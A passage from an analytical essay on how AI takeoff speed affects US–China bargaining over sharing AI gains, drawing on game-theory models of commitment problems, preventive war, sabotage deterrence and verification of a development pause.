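Forethought shows that waiting for news makes the surplus smaller on average, even though the news can push the odds back towards even. Neither side can expect the odds to move in a particular direction, because it would already have changed its estimate. But a move away from even odds reduces the surplus by more than an equal move towards them increases it. If America's chance of winning is 80 percent and will move to either 65 or 95 percent with equal probability, the surplus will either rise by 1,168 units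 or fall by 4,720, so its expected value drops from 8,409 to 6,633.

Economists know this effect from ordinary insurance. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity*, imagined a community whose corn harvest depends on which of two futures occurs. If people can only trade claims to the corn, a public forecast has no value to the community, although someone who learned it early and in secret could make a large profit. Public news can even do harm. According to *The Two Faces of Information*, common knowledge of who has suffered a shock limits how much risk people can trade. A forecast becomes useful when people can change what they produce in response. News about AI might similarly help governments write a safer agreement while making it harder for them to agree on shares.

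*International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty* (Na and Shin, 1998) reaches a similar conclusion about treaties. Countries form coalitions more easily when they are alike, and they are more alike before they learn who will suffer most, so better science can leave them worse off. The insurance argument fits AI better than climate change. Warming may harm many countries at once, leaving them little scope to insure each other, whereas in an AI race one side's loss is the other's gain.

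The leader may still prefer to wait. If the chance is again 80 percent and each country always gets the value of its gamble plus half the surplus, a deal today gives the United States 5,789 units and China 4,211. A deal after the news would give the United States either 5,186 or 8,154 units. It values that prospect at 6,503, so it holds out. China would get either 4,814 or 1,846, which it values at 2,981, so it wants to sign now.

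Forethought answers that the follower can offer the leader a larger share in return for not waiting. In this example, any deal today that gives the United States between 6,503 and 7,019 units is better for both countries than waiting. China would have to accept less than half of the surplus, and it is unclear whether a proud government would do that.

### What takeoff speed does to the insurance

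Forethought's model does not include takeoff speed, so what follows is inference. Speed probably affects how lopsided the outcome would be without a deal. A fast takeoff could turn a lead of a few months into complete dominance, whereas Cotton-Barratt and Ord expected a slow takeoff to leave several developers with advanced AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that at most one party could win a race, but also that slow development would give states time to adapt. The next table keeps even odds and logarithmic utility and changes only what the winner and loser would get.

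| Winner and loser without a deal | Value of the gamble to each | Gain from a certain 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 and 1 | 100 | 4,900 |
| 9,000 and 1,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| 7,000 and 3,000 | 4,583 | 417 |
| 5,500 and 4,500 | 4,975 | 25 |

If a slow takeoff would leave the loser with 3,000 units, insurance is worth less than a tenth as much as in the all-or-nothing case. Governments would then have much less reason to go to the trouble of negotiating a treaty.

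A fast takeoff also leaves less time to negotiate. If talks take two years and begin at even odds when takeoff begins, a six-month takeoff is over before they finish. In a ten-year takeoff, two years of news might move the odds to 70–30, and the all-or-nothing surplus would still be 9,353 units. If the talks instead begin two years before takeoff, they finish while the odds are still even in both cases, and governments expecting a fast takeoff have more reason to sign. So the insurance argument favours a fast takeoff only if governments see it coming and bargain beforehand.

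Pausing AI development could provide some of the missing time. MacAskill (2026), in *Idea*, proposes a convention to draft treaties, including on newly accessible resources, before the imbalance of power becomes irreversible. Countries that verifiably pause AI development could send delegates.

If a slow takeoff gradually reveals the likely winner, it gives the leader more opportunity to hold out. Each good year improves the leader's terms, so the leader may keep delaying a deal in the hope of another. If a fast takeoff depends on one sudden breakthrough, there are no good years to wait for, and a country that delays may find that it has lost. The length of takeoff matters less here than whether countries learn the likely winner gradually or all at once. If a ten-year takeoff brought exactly the same news as a one-year takeoff, in the same order, the leader would face much the same choice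 at each point, and diplomats would have ten times as long to make it an offer.

### Agreeing on the terms

In the all-or-nothing example with even odds, any split from 1–99 to 99–1 is better for both countries than the gamble. This surplus makes a deal attractive, but it also gives the countries a lot to argue about when they decide how to divide it.

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, modelled this difficulty. Two states first choose between two agreements. Each prefers a different one, and neither gets the benefits of cooperation until one gives in. They then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each can keep the agreement or break it. Governments that value the future more find it easier to keep an agreement, as in the basic cooperation threshold. But they also gain more from better terms, which they will enjoy for years, and lose less from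 a delay, so they may hold out longer and make the terms harder to settle.

In the model, the benefits of cooperation add up to 1 a year. A state gets x a year from the agreement it prefers and y from the other, so the prize for holding out is (x − y)/r, where r is the yearly discount rate. If the states do not settle at once, the expected delay is

(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]),

where c₁ and c₂ are any further yearly costs of having no agreement. With a choice between 60–40 and 40–60 and no further costs, the expected delay is ten months at a discount rate of 30 percent, two and a half years at 10 percent and five years at 5 percent.

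Fearon applies this argument to the early Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union both found the arms race costly and expected to face each other for decades, which should have favoured cooperation according to the usual theory. But in June 1955 John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, argued that the Soviet economy could not keep up forever, and that America's greater military potential gave it bargaining power that "should not be cheaply relinquished". A country that expects to pull ahead in AI could reason the same way.

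Large gains expected soon would strengthen that reasoning. With a discount factor of 0.9, a tenfold takeoff ten years away makes a better share worth 4.1 times as much as with no takeoff. If the takeoff is thirty years away, the better share is worth only 1.4 times as much. The loss from a month without an agreement is the same today in both cases. The timing argument for fast takeoff therefore has a drawback, because the nearby gains that would hold an agreement together also give each country a reason to fight over its share before signing.

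This changes if takeoff also ends the chance of a deal. Fearon finds that states settle sooner when the gains from cooperation are available for a shorter time, and a similar logic applies when either country may win outright at any moment. Suppose the two proposals are 6,000–4,000 and 4,000–6,000, and the fallback is the even gamble worth 100 units. On a logarithmic scale, a country that gives in loses 0.18 compared with getting its own proposal. If the race ends without a deal, it loses 1.60 compared with giving in. Because the second loss is about nine times the first, a country will keep holding out only if its rival is at least nine times as likely to give in at any moment as the race is to end. If both countries reason this way, the odds are about 18 to 1 that one gives in before the race ends, so they reach a deal about 95 percent of the time. With proposals of 9,000–1,000 and 1,000–9,000,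 they reach a deal only 68 percent of the time.

A faster race makes both countries give in sooner, which shortens the standoff but doesn't change either percentage. With the 6,000–4,000 proposals, the standoff lasts about six months on average if the race is expected to last ten years, and about ten days if it is expected to last six months. No government could draft and check a treaty of this size in ten days. The Americans and Soviets had already spent six years bargaining over a complete ban on nuclear tests by July 1963, when serious work began on the treaty that banned most of them.

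Countries also need to believe in the deadline. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, negotiators made the key concessions only in May 1967, just before the American government's authority to negotiate ran out. In the Uruguay Round, more than two decades later, they let such deadlines pass. Nobody can announce the date of a takeoff in advance, so governments might well ignore it, as negotiators did the Uruguay deadlines, until it was too late.

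In Fearon's model, states can choose between only two agreements. In models where they can offer any division and know each other's position, they typically agree at once, though they may still delay when each is unsure what the other would accept. An even split is also the obvious compromise, at least while the odds are close. A leader that waits for better terms may also get a weaker agreement. Fearon finds that a lopsided agreement between equally powerful states is harder to enforce, because the side with the worse share has more reason to break it. A less powerful state will accept a worse share, since it has more to lose without any agreement.

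### Signing before the stakes are clear

An early deal may also be a bad one. Forethought gives the example of Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums. A small group of insiders ended up with much of the wealth. A government could make the same mistake on a larger scale by, for example, signing away resources in space.

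One safeguard is to limit what the first agreement covers. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would be. Forethought suggests that a first AI agreement could cover only resources likely to be useful within about 20 years. But whichever side is stronger at renewal will set the new terms, and both may race to be the stronger one. A 20-year agreement would cover all of a five-year takeoff but expire partway through a 30-year one, perhaps just as the likely winner was becoming clear.

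Owen Cotton-Barratt, replying to Forethought and finm, proposed that countries agree only on general principles and trust wiser people in the future to work out fair terms. That lowers the risk of an early blunder, but it also gives countries less insurance against losing, because a country that had won in the meantime would strongly influence what counted as fair. Michael Dickens replied that two governments able to cooperate on superintelligence should agree not to build it until there is broad agreement on how to make it safe. If both kept to that, their odds of winning would probably shift more slowly, and they could put off dividing the gains without losing as much of the surplus.

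## The case that a fast takeoff destroys the bargain

A deal made before takeoff is worth little if the winner will not keep it afterwards. This commitment problem arises when one side cannot bind itself now and will later be strong enough to break a bargain that both sides would prefer. The other side can foresee this, so it may refuse the bargain, or even start a war while it still has a good chance of winning. A fast takeoff makes the problem worse because it shifts a lot of power in a short time.

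### How a shift in power leads to war

Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, showed that bargaining can fail even between two states that understand each other's strength and motives perfectly. The following two-period version uses invented numbers. In each period, a rising state and a declining state divide something worth 1. If they fight in the first period, the winner takes everything in both periods. The declining state would win with probability p₁ in the first period, but only with a lower probability p₂ in the second. Fighting reduces its payoff by c.

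Fighting now is worth p₁ + δp₁ − c to the declining state. If it waits, the most its rival can give it in the first period is everything, which is worth 1. The rival can also promise it a large share of the second period, but by then the rival will be strong enough to ignore the promise. Suppose the two divide the second period according to their strength at that point, so that the declining state gets p₂. Waiting is then worth at most 1 + δp₂, and the declining state fights if

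δ(p₁ − p₂) > 1 − p₁ + c.

The left side is what it loses by growing weaker. The right side is the most it can gain in the first period by staying at peace.

Let p₁ be 0.7, c be 0.2 and δ be 0.9. If the declining state's chance of winning will fall to 0.1, the left side is 0.54 and the right side is 0.50, so it fights even though the rising state offers it everything today. If its chance will fall only to 0.5, the left side is 0.18 and it stays at peace. The declining state fights if its chance will fall below about 0.14. That threshold rises to about 0.34 if the rising state would later leave the declining state only what it could get by fighting.

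In an AI race, the leader is the rising state and the follower is the declining one. For the follower, "winning" might mean wrecking the leader's project before it is finished. In Fearon's model, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect to be invaded. Fearon gives the example of the war over Kuwait. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but control of so much oil would have given it leverage over the American economy. Fearon also cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who judged that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war.

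Adding more periods makes fighting more attractive, because the winner keeps everything for longer and one period of concessions makes up for less of what the declining state will lose. In Fearon's own model, there are infinitely many periods and the rising state makes all the demands. With the same numbers as before, a fall from 0.7 to about 0.66 is then enough to cause a war.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows more generally that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power in a single period is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides save by not fighting. Powell had shown in 2004 that the same mechanism operates in models of coups and civil wars. In Powell's version of the preventive-war model, war destroys a fraction d of all future gains, and the declining state can bargain for everything that peace saves. If both states are very patient,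 they fight when the shift exceeds d/(1 − d). For example, if war would destroy a fifth of the gains, they fight when the shift exceeds 25 percentage points, and if war would destroy half, no shift is large enough to make them fight.

A war between nuclear powers could easily destroy more than half of what they were fighting over, so a deliberate war over AI looks unlikely under Powell's condition. Refusing a deal wastes much less. Suppose a follower can protect its position by keeping its own AI project, and this wastes only 5 percent of future gains. A shift of just over 5 points is then enough to make it refuse.

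### How slow a takeoff would have to be

A slower shift in power does less damage because the rising state has longer to compensate its rival. Suppose war would destroy a fifth of all future gains, and the declining state's chance of winning falls steadily from 70 to 10 percent during takeoff. If it fights at the start, it gets an average of 56 percent of each year's gains (70 percent of the four fifths that survive). If it waits, it can get at most all of the gains during takeoff and 28 percent afterwards, which is the 8 percent it could still win by fighting plus the 20 percent that war would destroy.

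A peaceful bargain is possible only if takeoff lasts long enough.

| Discount factor | Shortest takeoff that leaves room for a bargain |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2 years |
| 0.9 | 5 years |
| 0.95 | 10 years |

Patience makes this bargain harder to reach, although it makes cooperation in a repeated game easier to sustain. A patient government cares more about the years of weakness after takeoff, so its rival must compensate it for longer. Even where a bargain is possible, it may be politically absurd. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a five-year takeoff, the rising state would have to hand over nearly everything for five years.

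Slowing a takeoff can prevent a war that delaying it would only postpone. If the whole fall from 70 to 10 percent came in a single year two decades from now, the declining state could wait, but it would fight in the year before the fall.

### When the leader no longer needs a partner

These calculations assume that the rising state would still suffer significant losses in a war after takeoff. With a decisive strategic advantage, it could win with almost no losses and leave the follower with nothing instead of 28 percent. At a discount factor of 0.9, takeoff would then have to last eight years, rather than five, for a bargain to be possible. The follower might also risk a war that destroyed half of all future gains, since it would otherwise lose everything.

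Fearon compares the problem to two gunslingers. Each would most like to kill the other by stealth, but both prefer peace to a gunfight. Meeting repeatedly doesn't help them cooperate, because a dead gunslinger can't retaliate. Cotton-Barratt (2024) applies similar reasoning to AI in *AI takeoff and nuclear war*. Countries keep many of their promises today because others can punish them if they don't. A country that got far enough ahead in AI could take control of the world and prevent any punishment.

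In the earlier game between countries A and B, with a discount factor of 0.8, keeping the agreement is worth 20 and cheating is worth 15. That changes if cheating also brings some chance of a decisive strategic advantage, which would let the cheater take all 8 units the two had been sharing, every year from then on. If that chance is above about 21 percent, cheating is worth more than keeping the agreement. More patient governments would still keep the agreement at a somewhat higher chance, but no government would once the chance reaches one in three.

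The timing argument for a fast takeoff also fails if one country becomes dominant, because it relies on sharing to sustain itself after takeoff. Suppose AI then produces 80 a year and the agreement gives each country 40, but a dominant leader could take all 80. The leader would gain an extra 40 every year by breaking the agreement, with no later loss to fear. The more it values future gains, the more willing it is to break the agreement, so the follower has no reason to count on receiving its share after takeoff.

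The leader might still need something it couldn't take by force, such as the willing help of foreign scientists or chipmakers. If their help raised output from 80 to 90, the leader would give up to 10 in return, so the follower could get at most a ninth of the total.

It is far from certain that AI could make any country this dominant. In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that AI won't let a country reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces or build a perfect defence against them. Nobody could properly test such an attack in advance, and the defender could use decoys, unpredictable movements and computers with no outside connection. Even a country with a huge economic and military lead therefore couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

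If Fearon is right, the follower would probably keep its independence. But nuclear weapons would do little to protect its share of the gains, because hardly anyone would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over a missed payment. In the same collection, Karl Mueller warns that leaders might attack out of fear of a disarming strike, even if one was technically impossible.

### Races, first strikes and sabotage

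The power-shift model helps explain why competition gets worse when Root adds new weapons, repeated play or the option of striking first. "Wonder weapons" arriving with an AGI breakthrough would give one side a lot of power in a single step. The result for repeated play is more surprising, because cooperation in the basic sharing game depends on it. The reason may be that, as with the gunslingers, losing one round could leave a country unable to punish anyone in the next.

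Powell explains that the advantage of striking first is also a problem of shifting power, because a country that bargains instead of attacking gives its rival the chance to attack first and so gives up some of its own strength. Suppose whoever strikes first has a 65 percent chance of winning, and war destroys a fifth of the gains. Each country then needs at least 52 percent of the gains to hold back, so together they need more than there is to divide. Fearon doubts that this problem has caused many wars by itself. Even in July 1914, when European leaders strongly believed in the advantage of striking first, it became a concern only late in the crisis.

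In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, put survival first and understand what is at stake. They argue that only a very rapid jump in AI ability is likely to produce such an advantage, because if progress were gradual, other countries could keep up, or could see that they were losing and intervene. Dominance by one country, which does the most damage to a sharing agreement, is therefore most likely in a fast takeoff.

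Under these assumptions, a rival that saw the jump coming might attack data centres and chip factories, hoping to keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the leader to avoid that risk. Its rivals could fail to understand the importance of superintelligence, but Katzke and Futerman consider this inconsistent with the case for racing. The leader could keep its project secret, which they consider unlikely. Or its rivals could believe they had a good chance of winning the race, but this requires the race to be dangerously close.

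*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* treats an attack as less certain. Governments may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a government going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might accept that risk again if its rival's AI were visibly improving itself very rapidly.

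*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes using this danger as a deterrent. Each country would threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance, first with cyberattacks and, if those failed, with strikes on data centres. The punishment would come before the leader was strong enough to ignore it, so the repeated game would continue.

The threat of sabotage deters the leader only if sabotage is likely enough to work. Suppose continued sharing is worth 50 to the leader, while a bid for dominance is worth 100 if it succeeds and 20 if a rival sabotages it. The bid is then the better choice unless sabotage has at least a 62.5 percent chance of success. Experts disagree about whether cyberattacks could stop such a bid, and a fast takeoff would leave less time to try. Sabotage also requires much less sacrifice than war, so a nervous follower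 might resort to it after a small shift in power, even against a leader that meant to keep its promises. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

Sarah Kreps argues, in her collection with colleagues, that countries are most likely to misjudge each other during a long and ambiguous period before AGI, so a faster and more open race could be more stable. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed itself is the danger, because fierce competition leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety. Kreps's argument addresses uncertainty, but openness alone would not solve a commitment problem, since the states in Fearon's model go to war even without uncertainty.

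A long standoff can also become too expensive to maintain. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried about the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely and wondered whether the United States might have a duty to start a war at the best available moment. A slow AI race that forced both countries to spend heavily on defence for decades could tempt them to start a war for the same reason.

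### Giving power away before takeoff

In Fearon's model, a rising state can sometimes prevent a war by giving away some of the sources of its new strength. In the two-period example, the declining state fights if its chance of winning will fall to 10 percent, but not if it will fall only to 20 percent. The rising state may therefore prefer to transfer enough strength to keep its rival's chance at 20 percent. Fearon sees the same logic in the old European practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory let its rivals make gains too.

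A fast takeoff gives an AI leader a reason to share power and not just money, as long as the follower can still threaten it. The leader could do this by transferring chips, model weights or engineers. Cotton-Barratt also recommends early agreements on sharing power, partly because many people and institutions value power for its own sake and would not be satisfied with material benefits alone.

Transfers of power can create a commitment problem too. Powell discusses bargaining over strategic territory, such as the Golan Heights, where each concession strengthens the other side and invites further demands. States can still avoid war if small concessions shift the balance of power only slightly, but they may not if one more concession would shift it sharply. If war would destroy a fifth of the gains, the shift must be at least 25 percentage points to cause war in Powell's model. A shipment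 of chips that let a country begin automating its own AI research might conceivably have an effect that large, as might a follower's agreement to shut down its only advanced AI project.

### Making a dominant leader's promises credible

Patell and Guest (2026) ask in *Demonstrating Restraint* how the United States could credibly promise not to threaten other countries' survival, even if it gained a decisive strategic advantage and kept it. This is a much smaller commitment than a promise to share, since a leader could respect its rivals' independence and still keep all the gains. If a dominant leader can't make even this promise credible, other countries are unlikely to believe a promise of half the gains.

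They identify two main reasons the leading country might break its promise. A penalty that looks large today may seem trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. The country's intentions may also change, because new people take office or power changes those already there. In their model, an aggressive leader keeps its promise only if it would lose at least as much by breaking it as it would gain from dominance.

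A country that broke its promise would probably suffer little from the damage to its reputation. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign rival, and other countries would have little power to do so. Spending a lot of money in advance doesn't prove good faith, because an aggressive country would gladly spend as much to avoid an attack. It has even more to gain by reaching dominance safely.

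A deposit that the leader would forfeit by breaking the agreement is more promising, but it would have to be enormous. In the example above, a dominant leader gains 40 a year by ending the agreement. At a discount factor of 0.9, those gains are worth 400 in total. That is a hundred times the 4 a year the leader earned before takeoff, so it could not hand over such a large deposit in advance.

Patell and Guest suggest keeping many of the leader's AI chips in a country the leader doesn't control. The leader could use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the leader broke its promise. The deposit could grow with the leader's economy. A dominant leader might try to take the chips back by force, but it would have to overwhelm the host and the country it had cheated at the same time.

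Other proposals would make an attack physically harder. The leader could build weapons that fire only in response to aggression, or systems that automatically disable its own key assets if it strikes first. The nuclear deal with Iran is a partial precedent, because it provided for United Nations sanctions to return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted otherwise. Developers could also train AI models to refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty.

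All of these face problems of trust and technology. Each side would have an incentive to make the weapons misidentify who attacked first, and rivals would need to know that the leader had no unrestricted weapons or models. The leader could also use a restricted model to build an unrestricted successor. Forcing every later model to inherit the restrictions might prevent developers from correcting dangerous mistakes.

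Legal limits have gaps as well. A 2014 American bill would have required the president to consult Congress about significant armed conflicts, defined as combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last, or are likely to last, more than a week. A first strike by AI-controlled weapons might fall outside that definition because it could involve no soldiers and be over in an hour.

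Patell and Guest are more hopeful about cases where the follower doubts that dominance is possible, that the leader will achieve it, or that the leader would abuse it. Suppose the follower puts the three probabilities at 50, 60 and 50 percent, making the overall risk 15 percent, and would attack if the risk exceeded 10 percent. If reassurance lowered the chance of abuse to 30 percent, the overall risk would fall to 9 percent and the follower would not attack. The leader's promise might also need to last only until the follower caught up.

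### Restraint out of self-interest

Countries may not need strong promises if racing is dangerous enough. Katzke and Futerman argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. In a trust dilemma, unlike a prisoner's dilemma, each side wants to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

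With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is at least an 11 percent chance that its rival will too, so inspections could be far from perfect. The threshold is low because winning alone is worth only 2, which reflects the risks of war, of losing control of the AI and of a small group using it to seize power at home. A fast takeoff would increase the risk of losing control, because developers would have little time to find new safety methods as old ones failed. If a government thought winning alone was worth 9, it would need to see at least a 50 percent chance that its rival would hold back. If it thought winning alone was worth more than 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma.

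A country may build superintelligence even if it fears losing control of it. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it takes the smaller risk and builds superintelligence. To prevent this, an agreement would have to lower the US estimate of the chance that China builds superintelligence to below 10 percent.

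These dangers are a reason to avoid building superintelligence rather than a reason to share it afterwards. A country that had built it and kept control would already be past much of the danger, and would face the same temptation as any other dominant leader. The cooperation that shared dangers make possible in Root's model is likewise an effort to stop the technology from spreading, not an agreement to divide its gains.

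## The case that a slower takeoff gives time to detect and answer cheating

A country gains from secretly breaking an agreement only if the other side finds out too late to respond. The response window is the time a country has to detect and answer a rival's secret advance before it succeeds. If takeoff lasts a few weeks, the window may close before inspectors finish their first visit. If it lasts years, a country that discovers a secret project can still restart its own programme, stop sharing or sabotage the project, and the threat of this may deter both sides from cheating.

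### Time for institutions to form

The general case for a slow takeoff is older than the formal models. In 2014, Cotton-Barratt and Ord considered it mainly in terms of safety. Researchers don't know what form advanced AI will take, so much of their early work may prove useless. In a slow takeoff they could study the systems that posed the danger, which might make their work several times more valuable. Concern would also spread well beyond specialists. Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagined public support at least as strong as that for work on climate change, and perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as before. Having several advanced developers would also keep the balance of power closer to what it is now.

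Public concern and a stable balance of power would also help a sharing agreement. Governments make concessions more easily over a danger that voters take seriously, and a promise is easier to enforce when no country is far stronger than the rest. But Cotton-Barratt and Ord were unsure whether a world with several AI powers would be better overall. Their advice to safety researchers would also suit diplomats. They recommended preparing for a fast takeoff even while hoping for a slow one, because a fast takeoff would leave little time for anyone else to help.

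*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, an essay that reconstructs OpenAI's reasoning without fully endorsing it, applies the argument to regulation. Governments usually respond to events, and they need time to draft, approve and introduce new rules, so a month is worth more to them after very powerful systems have appeared than before. Leading developers could also agree to slow down once a test reveals a dangerous ability. One reader objected that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, because it depends mostly on the technology.

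By 2026 some people in the industry wanted to choose a slower takeoff. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that developers might have to pace AI so that society had time to "harden" around its new capabilities. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project called for spreading the development of superintelligence over many years, perhaps a decade, instead of a single year.

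Inspectors also need time to develop their methods. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that most ways of checking an AI agreement would require years of research. Given access, inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras in known data centres right away. A more ambitious method would attach a secure processor to each AI chip to record or restrict what the chip does. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years, then fit it to existing chips. If a six-month takeoff began tomorrow, countries would have to rely on visits, cameras, interviews and whistleblowers. But engineers could start work before takeoff begins, so a late takeoff would be as useful for this purpose as a slow one.

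### How a pause runs out of time

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan calculates how much time there would be to respond to cheating in one scenario, and asks whether it is enough. A leader and a follower have agreed to stop improving their AI for three years, much as in Plan A, a proposed American-Chinese pause. The follower is six months behind, but it would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped, because its progress would slow. About four-fifths of its initial progress comes from picking up the leader's ideas, and fewer of these remain as it catches up.

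Each country can keep to the pause or secretly advance. Gan assigns a value to each of the four possible outcomes.

| Outcome for a country | Value |
|---|---|
| It advances and its rival does not respond | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while its rival advances | 0.6 |

These values come from assumptions about what governments want. Survival is worth 1 and control over AI is worth another 4, which the two countries split evenly unless one gets ahead unopposed. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither country advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's value and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, for example, each has a 90 percent chance of getting 3, which is worth 2.7 on average, and subtracting 0.2 leaves 2.5.

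The temptation to cheat is therefore 0.7 and the surplus from the agreement is 1.5. If inspectors discover a secret project in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both get 1.0. The threat to restart is credible because racing is worth more than waiting, 1.0 against 0.6. If q is the chance of timely discovery, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2q, so it doesn't pay when

q ≥ 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent.

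This is the same as the cooperation threshold, except that the chance of timely discovery replaces the discount factor. Gan's game has only one round, so the result depends on how quickly inspectors discover cheating, not on how much governments care about the future.

Suppose inspectors detect a secret project at an average rate of m per month. The chance that they detect it within a response window of w months is 1 − e⁻ᵐʷ, which reaches the 32 percent needed for deterrence when m × w is about 0.383. With a 12-month window, m must be at least 0.032, so inspectors could take 31 months on average to find a project and still deter it. Halving the window doubles the required detection rate.

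Monitoring is expensive, and each country will spend at most its surplus of 1.5 on it. Gan sets the cost to each country at 27 times m. The countries can then afford enough monitoring only if

27 × 0.383/w ≤ 1.5,

which requires a window of at least 6.89 months. Gan calls this the critical window.

The follower's window starts at 12 months but shrinks during the pause. Although both countries have stopped improving their AI, their computing power still doubles every six months, so a secret project that starts later can catch up faster.

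| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time in months | Cost of enough monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 |

The cost passes 1.5 at month 18.9, and neither country is willing to accept it after that. The gap in ability between the two countries is still the same as on the first day, so an observer who watched only that gap would see no reason for the agreement to fail.

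If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last until month 31.8, when the planned end of the pause would be too close for a secret project to succeed. If it cost twice as much, the agreement could not start. A slow government response would also shorten the agreement. If the leader needed two months to restart after discovering a secret project, the agreement would last only until month 10.9. It would also end at month 10.9 if computing power doubled every three months instead of every six.

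These dates depend on assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and the cost of monitoring is also assumed. The model also treats overtaking the paused leader as a lasting gain for the follower, but in Gan's simulation, a leader that paused for the full three years would still finish takeoff first.

If monitoring is only just enough to deter cheating, a country that cheats anyway still has a 68 percent chance of succeeding. Reducing that chance to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring, which is more than the countries in the example could manage even on the first day.

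The threat to restart may also fail. In Gan's simulation, an unrestrained race has an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 40 percent in the game. At that risk, a leader that discovered a secret project would rather keep waiting than join a race, so no amount of monitoring would deter the follower. About six months of safety research during the pause make a race safe enough for the threat to work, and the agreement can then hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

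### Doubling the length of takeoff

An appendix to *Agreements Have a Clock* comes closest to a direct test of takeoff speed. The paper's main results assume that takeoff would last 18 months at full speed, and the appendix recalculates them for a 36-month takeoff. With the slower takeoff, the agreement lasts until month 19.1 instead of 18.9, and the follower's catch-up time after two years of pausing is 5.80 months instead of 5.74.

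Takeoff speed seems not to matter because of what Gan holds fixed. In both cases, the follower starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up. Doubling the length of takeoff roughly halves the gap in ability that a six-month lag creates, but it also roughly halves the speed at which the follower closes that gap, so the two effects cancel out. In a version where the follower relies entirely on its own research, the length of takeoff drops out of the formula for catch-up time.

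The result is very different if a secret project succeeds only after it has made a fixed amount of progress, enough to be decisive. Gan has another formula for this case, which applies to two countries with equal ability and computing power. If the project must complete the whole takeoff and the planned pause is long enough, the formula gives the following dates.

| Length of takeoff at full speed | Agreement can hold until |
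|---|---|
| 6 months | It cannot start |
| 9 months | Month 5.7 |
| 12 months | Month 12.4 |
| 18 months | Month 22.8 |
| 36 months | Month 46.1 |

The benefit of a slow takeoff depends on what cheating has to achieve. If overtaking a rival that is a few months ahead is enough, extra years of takeoff add almost no benefit, but if only far superhuman AI would be decisive, every extra month gives other nations more time to respond.

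Gan's agreement is also a pause rather than a division of gains. Countries that share gains can keep developing AI openly, so a cheat would run a separate project in secret. This can be modeled with the earlier game between countries A and B, where, at a discount factor of 0.8, a country does better by cheating if that gives it more than about a 21 percent chance of a decisive strategic advantage. Suppose a secret project needs the whole takeoff to succeed and always succeeds unless the other country finds it first. The shortest takeoff that a sharing agreement can survive is then as follows.

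| Average time to find a secret project | Shortest takeoff |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.7 months |
| 6 months | 9.4 months |
| 12 months | 18.8 months |

Any time needed to respond must be added to these figures. More patience helps only a little. If the average time to find a project is six months, even an extremely patient government would cheat in a takeoff shorter than about 6.6 months. This is a serious problem for the timing argument. The prospect of gains very soon may be a strong reason to keep sharing, but it doesn't deter a country that expects to take all of them before anyone notices.

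### Hidden leads

Cooperation can survive a delay in discovering cheating. *Games with Delays. A Frankenstein Approach* (2015) builds on work showing that players in a repeated game can adapt by waiting until the longest possible delay has passed before they respond. In the game between A and B, if each country needs k years to notice a breach, the cooperation threshold rises from 0.6 to the kth root of 0.6, which is 0.77 for a two-year delay and 0.90 for a five-year one. A patient government would still cooperate. But the cheater in that game gains only 3 extra units a year while undetected, and keeps no advantage afterwards.

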